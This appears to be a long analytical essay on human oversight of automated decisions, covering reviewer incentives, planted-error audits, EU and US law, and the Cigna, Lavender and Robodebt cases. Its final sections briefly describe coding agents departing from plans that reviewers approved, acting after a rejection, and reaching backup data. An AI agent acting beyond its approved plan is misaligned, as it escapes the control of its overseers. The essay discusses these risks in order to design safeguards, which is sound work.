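Suppose the benefits agency moves 30 of its 300 daily reviews from triage to random checks, dropping the 30 lowest-scoring claims in the reviewers' queue. If those claims contain six errors, reviewers would have caught 4.8 of them, compared with about 0.2 in 30 random claims. The agency would therefore make 4.6 fewer corrections a day, or about 1,150 fewer in a year of 250 working days. The new payslip layout caused 100 extra errors a day, so random checks would make up for the lost corrections if they revealed one such fault a year twelve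 working days sooner than complaints or other warnings would. After 20 working days with such a fault, reviewers would expect to have found nine errors in the random checks instead of the usual four, enough to prompt a closer look. Random checks are more worthwhile if the vendor updates the system every month, because each update can introduce new faults and makes earlier results less relevant.

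## Incentives: what makes a reviewer look carefully

A reviewer at the benefits agency who approves every claim unread is right 98% of the time, while a colleague who reads each claim and catches 70% of the errors is right 99.4% of the time. Over a day of 60 claims, the first reviewer misses 1.2 errors on average and the second about 0.4. On three days in ten, even the first reviewer misses none. Re-examining six of each reviewer's claims a day would take 50 working days to produce a sample of 300 for each reviewer, with about six missed errors in the first reviewer's sample and two in the second's.

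Economists call this a hidden-effort problem, or moral hazard. The agency sees the final decision but not whether anyone examined it, so it cannot tie pay to effort. The obvious alternative is to tie pay to whether the decision turns out to be right.

### Paying for correct decisions

Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School found that paying people to check AI outputs becomes more expensive as AI improves, which they call the human-AI contracting paradox. According to Knowledge at Wharton, when errors are rare, people spend effort checking outputs that are almost always correct, so the pay needed to keep them checking rises sharply.

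Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, prove a more general version. In their model the AI is wrong with probability *p*, and a reviewer chooses an effort *e* between 0 and 1. In the simplest case, *e* is also her catch rate, and it costs her *e*²/2. If she misses an error, the AI's answer stands. With a reward *R* for each correct output, she chooses *e* to maximise:

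*R* × (1 − *p* + *pe*) − *e*²/2

Extra effort raises the reviewer's expected reward at rate *pR* and her cost at rate *e*, so she stops adding effort when *e* = *pR*. The table shows what is needed to get an effort of 0.5, which costs her 0.125.

| AI error rate | Reward per correct output | Expected pay per output | Pay per error prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5 | 4.75 | 95 |
| 2% | 25 | 24.75 | 2,475 |
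| 1% | 50 | 49.75 | 9,950 |
| 0.1% | 500 | 499.75 | 999,500 |

At an error rate of 1%, a reviewer who copies the AI's answer earns 49.50 per output, and checking adds only 0.25. Nearly all of her pay therefore comes from the AI's accuracy. If the effort of flawless checking were worth $3 a claim to her, the agency would have to pay $300 for each correct decision to get her to catch half of the errors.

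Random spot checks don't solve this if the reward still depends on a correct answer, because the machine is usually right about the sampled claims too. Comparing two reviewers doesn't solve it either, because they will agree if both copy the machine. Colliard and Zhao (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Rents of Finance Workers*, describe the same free-riding among people who work on investments. Better AI makes a project more likely to succeed when the worker shirks, so she can command pay further above the minimum she would accept for the job.

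If an employer leaves the reward unchanged as the AI improves, the reviewer checks less. Suppose the reward stays at 25 while the AI's error rate falls from 3% to 2%. The reviewer's effort drops from 0.75 to 0.5, and the share of outputs that are still wrong after review rises from 0.75% to 1%.

Effort depends on what the reviewer believes the error rate is. Someone who thinks 4% of claims are wrong will try twice as hard as someone who thinks 2% are, whatever the true rate. Qi and Wang find that a firm may therefore gain little from correcting workers who underrate its AI, because the workers' extra effort can partly offset the gap between what they and the firm want.

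### What the proof leaves open

For rewards that rise in proportion to the number of correct outputs, Yin and colleagues prove that expected pay must grow at least as fast as 1/*p*. For any other payment rule that depends only on which outputs are correct, and never pays less for more of them, they give a weaker bound. If the reviewer is neutral towards risk, it is:

expected pay per output ≥ *C* × log(1/*p*)

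*C* depends on how much effort the employer wants. Each tenfold fall in the error rate adds the same amount to the minimum, so pay has no ceiling but may rise slowly.

The proof requires a single payment rule to sustain effort at every possible error rate. An employer that knows the error rate can pay less. At 1%, it could pay a bonus of 82 for each batch of 100 outputs if all of them are correct after review. In the simple model, this produces an effort of 0.5 at an average cost of about 50 per batch, or 0.50 per output, a hundredth of the cost in the table. But checking whether all 100 outputs are correct takes scarce review time. A reviewer who reads nothing would still collect the bonus 37% of the time, and one who realises that she has missed an error has no reason to read the rest of the batch.

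Payments in the model also can't be negative. If fines were allowed, the employer could pay the reviewer 0.375 per output and fine her 50 for each wrong one. She would again choose an effort of 0.5, and her average pay would be 0.125 per output, just enough to cover the effort. But each fine would equal her pay for 133 outputs, and she would incur one about every 200 outputs. Few employees would accept that, and labour law may forbid it. The threat of dismissal works similarly for someone whose job is worth much more to her than her next best option, as does personal liability for a doctor or lawyer.

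An agency can also avoid the bound by paying for corrections instead of correct outputs, because the payment then depends on the machine's answer as well as the final one. If the agency keeps the machine's drafts, it can see which decisions a reviewer changed and confirm that the changes were right. At an error rate of 1%, a reward of 50 for each genuine correction also produces an effort of 0.5, but costs only 0.25 per output on average, because the reviewer earns nothing when the machine was right.

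That makes the paradox less serious than it first appears. But a reward for corrections works poorly when errors are very rare. With one error in 100,000, the reward would have to be 50,000, and a reviewer who handled 60 claims a day would collect it about once in 13 years.

### Seeded errors

Yin and colleagues propose that the employer make errors more common on purpose. It forces the AI to give a wrong answer in a share *ρ* of cases and pays a bonus *b* whenever the reviewer corrects one. She knows the share but not which cases are seeded, so she chooses:

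*e* = *ρb*

If 5% of cases are seeded and the bonus is 10, the reviewer's effort is 0.5 and the expected bonus is 0.25 per output. The AI's error rate doesn't appear in the formula, so the cost is the same whether the AI is wrong in 10% of cases or 0.001%. The reviewer collects the bonus once in every 40 cases, which is more than once a day at the agency. Seeding 1% of cases with a bonus of 50 would produce the same effort for the same expected payment.

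Airport security services already insert errors of this kind. Software adds an image of a weapon to the X-ray of a passenger's bag, then shows the screener a message saying that the image was a test.

The incentive fails if reviewers can recognise the seeds, because they will then work hard on those and ignore the rest. If they can partly tell seeds from ordinary cases, and put the chance that an ordinary case is seeded at 4% instead of 5%, their effort on it falls from 0.5 to 0.4. Yin and colleagues think the safest seeds are genuine mistakes that people have already found and corrected. If the agency ever discovered that it was wrong to refuse the woman's claim, it could reuse the claim, with the names and dates changed, to see who opens the payslip. But the supply of old mistakes is limited, and they give reviewers practice only with faults the agency already knows about. Deliberate alterations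 are easier to produce in quantity but may look unlike the system's real errors. That difference matters less where finding an error is most of the work and fixing it is easy, as in proofreading.

Seeds also take up reviewers' time. If 5% of the agency's 300 daily reviews are seeds, they take 90 minutes and displace 15 real claims. If the displaced claims are average, the agency still catches more errors overall as long as the seeds raise the catch rate by more than about a twentieth, for example from 50% to 53%. That seems easy to achieve. The seed results also give the agency the catch rate it needs to interpret its random checks. The best share of seeds depends on what else the employer pays. In one of Yin and colleagues' formulas for data labelling, a base payment of 1 per case and a bonus of 10 imply seeding about 9% of cases.

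The third danger is that a seeded error takes effect. Reviewers who catch half of the agency's 15 seeds will approve seven or eight false letters a day, and the agency's software has to stop every one without marking it in a way that reviewers could notice. If it fails once, a real claimant receives a refusal that the agency knew was wrong. A software company runs a similar risk when it plants a security flaw in a proposed change, because a colleague may approve the change and the system may install it. The risk is smaller at an airport, because the weapon exists only on the screen. Yin and colleagues' budget includes a cost for making and verifying each seed, but none for a seed that takes effect.

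They tested their method on survey and protein data, and report that it reached the same precision as the alternatives for about 80% less money on the survey data and 70% less on the protein data. The reviewers were simulated and followed the model's own formula for effort. On the survey data, the method still did better when the simulated reviewers responded only 25% to 75% as strongly as the employer expected. These results support the arithmetic, but they don't show how people react to a bonus for finding planted mistakes.

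### Workers who choose whether to check

Unlike the agency's reviewers, who have to use the system, many workers can decide whether to give a task to AI and how closely to check the result. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models a worker who makes both choices and redoes the task herself if she finds an error. She ends up doing everything herself, delegating everything without checking, or delegating everything and checking it.

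In the paper's main example, the worker gets 75% of tasks right and the AI 65%. Success is worth 14 units more to the worker than failure, so the ten percentage points she gains by doing a task herself are worth 1.4. Suppose two workers are both poor at checking AI output. One needs 1.3 units of effort to do a task, so she does the work herself and gets 75% right. The other needs 1.5, so she delegates every task without checking, and 65% are right. A small difference in the effort they need therefore changes the employer's success rate by ten percentage points.

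A small increase in checking skill can cause the same kind of jump. Suppose the effort a task requires of the worker is set at 1. With a checking ability of 0.35 on the model's scale, she does everything herself, but at 0.36 she delegates everything, puts in about three-quarters of the maximum checking effort and finds 35% of the AI's errors. Her success rate drops from 75% to 74.3%, but she prefers delegating because it takes less effort overall. Better AI can also make results worse. If the AI's accuracy rises from 65% to 70%, a poor checker whose tasks require the same effort stops doing them herself, and her success rate falls from 75% to 70%.

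The jumps occur because each additional task the worker delegates brings her the same gain or loss, so she delegates all of them or none. A real worker would probably delegate the easiest tasks first. When Huang and colleagues add a cost that rises with the share delegated, the switch becomes gradual, although some workers still delegate more than their employer would like. In the example above, the step from no checking to some checking is gradual even without this added cost. A manager should therefore expect workers with similar skills to use AI differently, but changes in their use may not be sudden.

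Huang and colleagues also show how to fit the model to data from one clinician who read 38 chest X-rays with and without AI. Without AI, the clinician matched the experts on all 14 conditions in 17 of the 38 cases. With AI, the clinician matched them in 15 and took about a third less time. The AI alone matched them in 14 cases. Huang and colleagues infer from these results that the clinician caught about 9% of the AI's errors, but the estimate depends on a single case, and they don't present the exercise as a test of the model.

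An employer that can observe checking can pay for it directly, and in the model such a reward leads more workers to check what they delegate. The agency could log whether a reviewer opened the payslip before she approved a refusal. But if it paid a bonus for opening payslips, reviewers would soon open every payslip, and some would not read them. The log is more useful for identifying reviews that can't have been careful, such as a refusal approved in four seconds with the evidence unopened.

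### Experiments on effort and accountability

Stanford HAI's *When the Best AI Isn't Necessarily the Best AI* describes theoretical work by the economist Susan Athey and colleagues and warns that giving AI too much authority can reduce people's motivation. Human resources managers, for example, might put less effort into finding outstanding candidates.

Dell'Acqua, in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, tested a similar idea in a field experiment in which 181 professional recruiters reviewed nearly 8,000 résumés. Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, quotes an account of the experiment by the management scholar Ethan Mollick. According to Mollick, each recruiter judged the mathematical ability of 44 applicants, and recruiters with high-quality AI became careless and made worse decisions than those with low-quality AI or none. This fits the prediction that better AI reduces effort, but it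 doesn't show that the recruiters were responding to incentives, because people who simply overrated the AI would behave the same way.

In an experiment on accountability led by Emma Wiles of Boston University, about 1,200 managers in finance and human resources had 20 minutes to review five documents with built-in errors, according to HCAMag's *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee*. The researchers told some of them that an AI tool had produced the documents and others that an "AI employee" named ALEX-3 had. MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *Adding AI to the Org Chart* reports that treating AI as an employee shifted accountability away from people and lowered the quality of review.

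The effect depended on where the managers worked. Among those whose organisations already listed AI on the organisation chart, the employee label reduced the number of errors caught by 16% and increased requests for further review by 44%, even though the documents were identical. Among the others, the label made little detectable difference. Organisations that list AI as staff may differ in other ways, so the listing itself may not explain why their managers responded to the label.

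Cost also affected how often managers asked for a second opinion. Success reports that in the control group, 98% asked for an additional review when it was free and 45% when it carried a cost. An organisation that lets staff pass on work at no cost should therefore expect them to pass on nearly all of it, to colleagues whose time is just as scarce. The figures don't show whether managers who kept a document then read it more carefully.

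None of these comparisons varied what people earned for catching an error. The closest evidence is a laboratory finding that rewards improve the detection of rare targets, though less than making the targets more common does. The agency could isolate the effect of a bonus by planting errors throughout the year, announcing the bonus in randomly chosen weeks, and comparing catch rates in weeks with and without it. It should also count false alarms, because reviewers who expect planted errors may start to reject correct claims.

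### When careful review costs more than it saves

Even if the agency could see effort perfectly, review wouldn't be worthwhile when errors are rare enough. Suppose a six-minute review costs $3 in wages and catches 80% of errors, and each error costs a claimant $2,400. Ignoring false alarms, review is worthwhile if more than one claim in 640 is wrong. The threshold is higher when the agency can't see effort. In the seeded-error example, the reviewer was paid 0.25 for effort that cost her 0.125. If the agency likewise has to pay double, or $6, for a careful review, it breaks even at one error in 320 claims. Between these two error rates, a review is worth more than the $3 it costs in wages but less than the $6 the agency would have to pay.

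Knowledge at Wharton lists three things a firm might rationally do in that position. It might limit or delay its use of advanced AI, rely on the AI alone and accept occasional failures, or choose a less reliable system that keeps people engaged. The third option is hard to defend when a firm can seed errors, since seeded errors keep reviewers alert without adding to the mistakes the system makes for real customers.

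A better option is AI whose failures are predictable. Suppose the agency knows that all of a system's errors fall in a particular tenth of its claims, where 20% are wrong. Reviewers can then skip the rest. The reward per correct decision needed for an effort of 0.5 drops from 25 to 2.5, and the agency pays it on only a tenth as many claims. Triage has a similar effect, because it fills the reviewers' queue with claims worth checking carefully. In Wharton Human AI Research's account of a discussion with Cachon, he describes knowing when to let AI take a task as a separate skill from reviewing or fixing its work.

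Firms may also redesign the job so that it no longer requires care. In *Toward a Bad Job Economy*, Fahn, Li and Sun (2026) assume that AI makes acceptable work much easier but careful work only slightly easier. Suppose careful work always succeeds and careless work succeeds 80% of the time. Each success is worth 80 to the firm, which can withhold pay after a failure but can't impose a fine.

| | Before AI | With AI |
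|---|---|---|
| Worker's cost of careful work | 10 | 9 |
| Worker's cost of careless work | 6 | 3 |
| Wage needed for careful work | 20 | 30 |
| Firm's profit from careful work | 60 | 50 |
| Firm's profit from careless work | 58 | 61 |

AI makes carelessness more tempting, so the firm would have to pay more for careful work. It therefore switches to a low-paid job that requires only acceptable output. The firm's profit rises by 1, while the worker, who used to earn 10 more than was needed to compensate her for her effort, now earns no more than is needed. Together they are worse off, although AI has made both careful and careless work easier. The result depends on the assumption that AI helps careless work more, and a tool that led reviewers straight to the relevant evidence could reverse it.

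The decision to stop checking also depends on who is liable for errors. De Chiara, Manna and Singh (2026), in *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations*, model an expert, such as a doctor or lawyer, who can check an AI's advice before taking an action that might harm a client. Making the expert liable gives her the right incentive to check, but leaves the AI's developer with little reason to improve its accuracy. De Chiara and colleagues conclude that expert liability is worthwhile only if it induces checking, and that it is better to hold the developer liable once the AI is accurate enough for people to stop checking. They also find that improving the AI can harm clients if the expert stops checking before the AI is accurate enough to be safe without it.

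## Nominal and effective review in law and in practice

A firm that finds careful review too expensive may still be legally required to provide some kind of review. The cheapest way to comply is nominal review, in which a person formally reviews the decision but lacks the time, information, skill or authority to change the outcome. Effective review detects and corrects a substantial share of errors. Both can produce the same signed letter, so it matters a great deal what the law requires an organisation to provide and to prove.

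### Article 22 and the SCHUFA judgment

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), formally *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them, as a refusal of housing support does. Article 22 allows exceptions where the decision is necessary for a contract, where the person explicitly consents, or where a law authorises it and protects the person's rights. The person can then at least give their side, contest the decision and ask for a human to intervene.

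If the benefits agency were in the EU, it would need a law to authorise the 9,700 decisions a day that its reviewers never open. The woman with the back pay could ask for a person to reconsider her refusal, but only after she had received it. The UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, points out that when decisions are solely automated, a person has to intervene only case by case. The workload then depends on how many people ask.

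Under official guidance on the regulation, the agency couldn't avoid Article 22 by having its reviewers open every claim for 10.8 seconds, because a person who routinely applies the machine's result without influencing it doesn't count as human involvement. In the guidance that the ICO quotes, a reviewer needs "the appropriate authority and capability to change the decision" and must assess all the relevant data. This standard sets no minimum time or maximum caseload, but nobody could assess all the data in a claim in 10.8 seconds if finding and comparing the payslip alone takes three minutes.

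Article 22 also gives organisations a reason to use nominal reviewers, since an organisation that passes them off as genuine escapes the prohibition. A court case in Germany tested a similar way around it. SCHUFA, a private company, sells lenders scores that predict whether a person will repay. A lender turned down a woman, known in the case as OQ, after receiving unfavourable information from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA to show her the data it held and to erase some that she said was wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It said its clients, not SCHUFA, made the decisions.

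In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that producing a credit score is an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court had found that banks almost always refuse a loan when the score is too low. The judges were also concerned that if only the lender made a decision, it would owe the loan applicant an explanation it couldn't give, while the credit agency SCHUFA, which could explain the score, would have no duty to do so. Scoring of this kind is therefore unlawful unless one of the exceptions in Article 22 of the GDPR applies.

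After this judgment, a bank employee's signature does not settle whether a person made the decision. She may have full authority to grant the loan, but she can't check a score whose components are secret. The Court did not say how often a lender may agree with the score before it counts as drawing strongly on it, and agreement alone would be a poor test. A bank might agree with 95% of scores because it relies on them or because its own analysis leads to the same answers. It could find out which by hiding the score from loan officers in a random sample of applications and comparing their decisions with those made on the other applications.

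### The conditions in the AI Act

The AI Act's duties apply to systems that it classifies as high-risk. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, the European Commission's draft guidelines state that human involvement does not remove a system from this category. A company therefore gains no exemption from the Act by adding a nominal reviewer.

The European Commission's *Article 14* requires the provider of a high-risk system to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. The provider must enable them to understand what the system can and cannot do, stay aware of automation bias, interpret and override the system's output, and stop the system. The Commission's *Article 26* requires the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, to choose people who have "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support".

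Neither article sets a time per case or a caseload, and Article 26 leaves deployers free to organise their own resources. A regulator could argue that "necessary support" includes enough time for review, but would have to argue this separately for each organisation. The articles also don't address reviewers' incentives. An agency could appoint competent, well-trained reviewers with full authority, then reward them for the number of files they close, as Robodebt's managers did.

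The duty on automation bias is also weak. Reviewers who are aware of the bias can still be influenced by it, and in some of the studies described earlier, training reduced errors of commission but not of omission. The duty also falls on the provider, who can put a warning on the screen but does not control how many cases the deployer gives each reviewer.

Under Article 14, a deployer of a system that identifies people remotely from their faces or other biometric data may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. Separate checks stop the second person from copying the first, but the same lookalike can still fool both. Suppose each person rejects 70% of false matches. If their mistakes are independent, both will accept only 9% of false matches, but if the same lookalikes fool both, they will accept 30%, the same as one person would alone.

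The two-person rule doesn't apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum if it is disproportionate under EU or national law. A false match in these fields can lead to an arrest or a deportation, so a government may drop the second check where a mistake would do the most harm. The reason for the exemption may be that authorities in these fields handle many matches at short notice.

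None of these duties applies yet. Amendments to the Act that took effect on 27 July 2026 gave businesses more time, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now lists start dates of 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses listed in the Act, such as deciding on benefits, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that other EU safety laws cover. Some organisations may need that time. According to an article published by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, teams asked to document their human oversight tend to point to an organisational chart and assume it is enough.

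### A limit of 100 slides a day

American law limits the caseload for one narrow task, screening cervical smears for signs of cancer. Specialists called cytotechnologists examine the smears under a microscope. The work is repetitive, and most smears are normal. Federal rules allow one person to examine at most 100 slides in any 24 hours. The limit applies across all laboratories, so a screener can't double her load by taking a second job.

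Someone who screens 100 slides in an eight-hour day has an average of 4.8 minutes for each. The Wadsworth Center (2026), New York State's public health laboratory, has proposed standards that would allow 80 gynaecological slides in a working day of at least eight hours. That is six minutes a slide, the same as the benefits agency allows for a claim. Someone who screens for only four hours may examine half as many.

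The federal figure is a maximum, and laboratories may not use it as a performance target. A supervisor must set a personal limit for each screener, based on her accuracy, and reassess it at least every six months. To measure her accuracy, the laboratory re-examines 10% of the slides she called negative and compares her readings with the supervisor's on other slides. Suppose she reads 80 slides a day and calls 76 of them negative. Over 125 working days, colleagues would re-examine about 950 of these negatives. They would expect to find 19 errors if 2% of her negatives were wrong, and about five if 0.5% were wrong. The supervisor could therefore recognise a careless screener within six months, provided the second readers are careful.

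New York's version also guards against careless second reading. Under a standard proposed by the Wadsworth Center (2016), the re-examined slides include some chosen at random and some from patients at higher risk of cervical cancer. These slides count towards the second reader's own limit, so a laboratory can't add the checks to a full day's work.

Counting slides is more complicated when a screener looks only at the parts of a slide that software selects. CAP Today's *Cytology screening limits, by the numbers* reports that such a slide counts as half if she sees nothing abnormal. If she sees something abnormal, she must examine the whole slide, which then counts as one and a half. A screener who never sees anything suspicious could therefore read 200 slides a day, at 2.4 minutes each. One who examines 10% of slides in full reaches her limit at about 167, and one who examines 30% in full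 reaches it at 125. The formula sensibly allots three times as much time to a suspicious slide. But a laboratory that earns a fee per slide makes more from screeners who find fewer abnormalities, because they can read more slides.

Roberson (2012), in a public comment to a federal advisory committee, objected that the 100-slide limit dates from before automated screening. Gill (2012), in *Automated Cytology Workload*, thought almost any lower limit would be an improvement but that changing the number alone would not be enough. Enforcement also depends on records, and inspectors found that one laboratory could not document the workload limit for any of its three screeners.

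| Rule | Conditions for the reviewer | Limit on time or caseload | Test of the reviewer's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22, with official guidance | Authority, capability, all the relevant data | None | None |
| AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Competence, training, authority, support, awareness of automation bias | None | None |
| US rule for cervical smears | Personal limit based on performance | 100 slides in 24 hours | Re-examination of at least 10% of negatives |

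A legal limit on caseload lets a legislature estimate what review will cost. If a law required a person to sign each of the agency's 10,000 daily decisions and limited each reviewer to 80 a day, the agency would need 125 reviewers. If the law asked only for competent people with authority, the agency could keep its five reviewers until someone proved that they weren't enough. But a single limit would suit claims less well than slides, because a travel grant takes three minutes to review and a self-employed claimant's accounts might take an hour. The agency would need weights like those used for machine-read slides, and someone would have to keep them up to date.

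### Three reviews that failed or may have failed

The American health insurer Cigna used a program called PxDx to check whether the tests and procedures doctors billed for matched the diagnoses for which it would pay. ProPublica, a non-profit newsroom, reported in 2023 that when they did not match, Cigna's doctors signed the denials in batches without opening the patients' files. Cigna disputed the report, saying that the program used no AI, sped up payment for routine procedures, and could not deny anyone care because it ran only after treatment. Patients sued, and in 2025 a federal judge allowed part of their case to proceed.

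The doctors had the skill to judge a claim and the authority to approve it. According to ProPublica's account, they lacked information, and their reviews were fast because a doctor who sees only a list of mismatched codes has nothing more to examine. If comparing codes needs no medical judgment, as Cigna's description suggests, the doctor's signature added little; otherwise, the doctor needed to see the file to review the claim properly. Financial motive may also have mattered, because an insurer keeps the money when it wrongly denies a claim and pays for the doctor's time whether or not the denial is right.

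The reports about Israel's targeting in Gaza concern decisions that no appeal can reverse. In 2024 the magazine +972 and the Hebrew news site Local Call quoted unnamed Israeli intelligence officers who described an AI system called Lavender that marked people as suspected militants. The officers said they spent only seconds on each name before approving an attack, mainly to confirm that the target was a man. They said the army had dropped fuller checks after manually reviewing a random sample and deciding that the system was accurate enough. The army denied using an AI system to identify militants, described its software as a database that helps analysts combine intelligence, and said analysts must examine every target independently. The officers' anonymous testimony and the army's general denial are not enough to establish which account is correct.

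If the officers' account is right, coverage was complete, but the catch rate for the most serious error was close to zero. The reviewers lacked time, and they used what they had to check that the target was a man, which could reveal that the system had marked a woman but not that it had marked the wrong man. The random sample doesn't fix this. An army can use a sample to estimate how many people on a list are there by mistake, but the estimate protects none of them unless someone then examines their cases.

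Australia's Robodebt scheme failed partly because volume targets discouraged staff from checking debt notices, and partly because the government assumed that people earned their annual income evenly through the year. Better-motivated staff could not have removed the second problem. If a woman earned $2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, then lost her job and claimed benefits for the other 13, averaging would make her appear to have earned $1,000 every fortnight and hidden earnings while unemployed. Before Robodebt, staff investigated such differences by hand and could ask employers for details. The new scheme dropped this step and left recipients to disprove the debt, so the government could send far more notices than its staff could have investigated.

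Ministers defended the scheme by saying that recipients had the chance to correct the figures. In 2019 the government conceded in court that a debt based on averaging alone was unlawful, and it later repaid the money. A royal commission condemned the scheme in 2023, and in 2025 the government agreed to pay victims further compensation. An employee who reviewed a notice could at most have cancelled that one debt, because reviewing individual notices gave nobody the authority to stop the averaging.

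### Whether oversight rules legitimise bad systems

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), the policy scholar Ben Green argues that we should expect such failures from rules that put a person in charge of an algorithm. These rules assume that people can spot and correct an algorithm's mistakes, but research mostly finds that they cannot do so reliably. The rules also cause harm by letting governments adopt systems too unreliable to run alone, on the promise of human oversight. When such a system fails, blame falls on the employee who signed the decision rather than on the officials who bought the system or the company that built it.

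Green proposes that an agency should first have to justify using an algorithm for the decision at all. If it plans to rely on human oversight, it should have to produce evidence that this oversight works, and the public should be able to examine that evidence before the system goes live. The agency in the running example would fail this test because its reviewers, when picking claims at random, stop about four of the 200 errors a day.

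An experiment by the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's scientific service, supports part of Green's argument. Professionals in Germany and Italy made hiring and lending decisions with advice from an AI system. Some received advice that discriminated against certain applicants, and others from a system designed to be fair. Participants were about as likely to follow the discriminatory advice as the fair advice, so their oversight did not protect against the system's bias. Making the advice fair did not remove discrimination either, because the overseers had their own biases.

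Discrimination is especially hard to catch one case at a time. Suppose a system recommends 60 of 100 equally qualified men for interview and 40 of 100 equally qualified women. Nothing in a rejected woman's file shows that the system treats women worse, so a reviewer could study it at length and miss a disparity that an analyst would quickly see in the totals. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence against relying on individual review to prevent discrimination than against individual review in general.

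Defenders of a right to review reply that a reviewer can help the person in front of her without supervising the whole system. Someone with a name and a duty to respond can hear an objection, explain the result and correct a mistake. Review on request also avoids several of the limits on attention. Suppose 20% of people with a wrong decision ask the agency for a review, and 1% of everyone else does. Reviewers then receive 138 requests a day, of which 40, or 29%, involve an error. A random sample of 138 claims would include about three errors. The woman would also tell the reviewer about her back pay, so the reviewer would know which line of the payslip to read. At a catch rate of 80%, reviewers would correct 32 errors a day, and the requests would take less than half of their time.

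The reply is strong, but it addresses a narrower question than Green's. In this example, 160 people a day receive a wrong decision and never ask for a review, perhaps because they don't understand the letter or assume the computer is right. Some people whom the system overpays will also keep quiet. Robodebt shows how a right to object can become an excuse, since a government that relies on people to report its mistakes has less reason to prevent them. Review on request is a good way to give redress, but Green is right to demand evidence in advance, because such review doesn't justify switching on a system whose error rate nobody has measured.

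### What would prove that review works

Time spent on each case is the measure organisations most often have, because their software logs it. A very short time can indicate a careless review, but a long time is much weaker evidence of a careful one, since a file can stay open while the reviewer answers the telephone. Averages also hide how time varies between cases. A screener who reads 100 slides in eight hours might spend one minute on each of 50 slides and more than eight and a half minutes on each of the others. She may be using her experience to give harder slides more time, or she may be rushing the slides she reads after lunch.

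The override rate, the share of outputs that reviewers change, is nearly as easy to collect and easier to misread. Suppose two reviewers each examine 10,000 claims, of which 200 are wrongly decided, and each changes 150 decisions. One corrects 140 errors and wrongly changes ten correct decisions. The other changes decisions at random, so she corrects three errors and creates 147 new ones. Both have an override rate of 1.5%. A regulator who demanded a minimum rate would encourage the second reviewer's approach, because changing decisions at random is quicker than reading them.

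Override rates become more informative once random checks have established how many outputs are wrong. Reviewers can't correct more errors than the number of decisions they change, so:

catch rate ≤ override rate ÷ error rate

If 2% of the claims that reviewers examine are wrong and the reviewers change 0.5% of the claims, they catch at most a quarter of the errors, and fewer if some of their changes are false alarms. If they change none of 1,000 claims, they have missed about 20 errors. This calculation gives only an upper limit, so it can show that review is nominal but not that it is effective. It also requires an error rate for the claims that reviewers see, which triage can make much higher than the average for all claims.

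Only the catch rate measures detection directly, and a small test with planted errors gives just a rough estimate of it. If reviewers find 35 of 50 planted errors, their true catch rate could plausibly be between 56% and 81%. That range is high enough to rule out nominal review of those errors, but too wide to tell a good team from a mediocre one. The test also doesn't measure how well reviewers catch kinds of error it left out.

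A reviewer can detect an error without correcting it, as Poland's job advisers might have done when their managers discouraged changes. The agency should therefore keep tracking each planted error after someone flags it, and record whether the reviewer could change the decision and did so before the letter was due to go out. It should also report false alarms alongside the result.

The rule for cervical smears comes closest to requiring this kind of evidence, because laboratories must keep testing screeners on real slides and adjust their workloads based on the results. The regulators who will enforce the AI Act could ask for something similar without new legislation, because Article 14 requires that people be able to oversee a system "effectively". A deployer that doesn't know how often the system errs or what share of the errors its reviewers catch has little basis for claiming that they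 can.

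## Designing work so that less human review is needed

An organisation that can't show that its reviewers catch errors may do better to redesign the work than to hire more reviewers. It can ask people for approval less often, make mistakes easier to undo, produce less, or automate part of the checking.

### Approving plans instead of steps

A coding agent that moves customer records to a new database might run 50 commands. At 30 seconds each, a user would need 25 minutes to approve them all. If she instead reviews only the agent's plan, for five minutes, and the two commands that delete old records, for two minutes each, she makes three decisions in nine minutes. She also avoids the long run of safe requests that seems to dull people's attention.

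*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* recommends placing human decisions at defined points because people can't approve every action once agents carry out long chains of them. It would choose those points by an action's risk, reversibility and sensitivity, and relax the requirements for agents that prove reliable. Mitchell and colleagues suggest batch review, in which the agent finishes a logical unit of work and then shows all the changes together, so the user can judge related actions in context.

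After a reviewer approves a plan, the agent may still do something the plan did not mention. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what the agent would do. If the agent has a 1% chance of departing from the plan at each of the 48 commands nobody approves, it has a 38% chance of departing at least once. Software can reduce this risk by blocking commands outside the plan, such as one that writes to a database the plan doesn't list.

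There is little evidence on how well people judge plans in real work. Claude Code users reject far more plans than commands, but this doesn't show how many faulty plans they approve. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) finds that most research on overseeing AI either uses artificial checking tasks or is largely conceptual.

In *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, Jarmak (2026) recommends extending an agent's authority one class of action at a time and always keeping some actions under human approval. By the rule of three, 300 edits without an error support an upper bound of 1% on the error rate for edits, but they are not evidence about deletions. Jarmak also warns that a rejection must stop the action. Some review steps only record the objection, and the agent can still go ahead.

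### Actions that people can undo

If people can reverse an action, they don't have to check it before it takes effect. For example, if an agent moves files to a holding folder for 30 days instead of deleting them, reviewers can check the folder when they have time or wait for someone to miss a file. Reversibility saves reviewers from urgent interruptions, but it reduces the total amount of review only if people learn in the meantime which actions need it.

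A longer holding period gives people more time to notice mistakes before they become permanent. If there is a 5% chance each day that someone notices a wrongly deleted file, people would notice 30% of such mistakes within seven days and 79% within 30 days. An old mistake can be harder to undo than a recent one, though, because other people may have built on it.

A backup protects data only if the same fault can't destroy both copies. Jarmak describes a database incident in which a single failure could reach both the main data and the recovery data. To prevent this, the company has to store the recovery copy where the agent can't access it. A warning in the agent's instructions doesn't solve the problem, because the agent keeps the same access.

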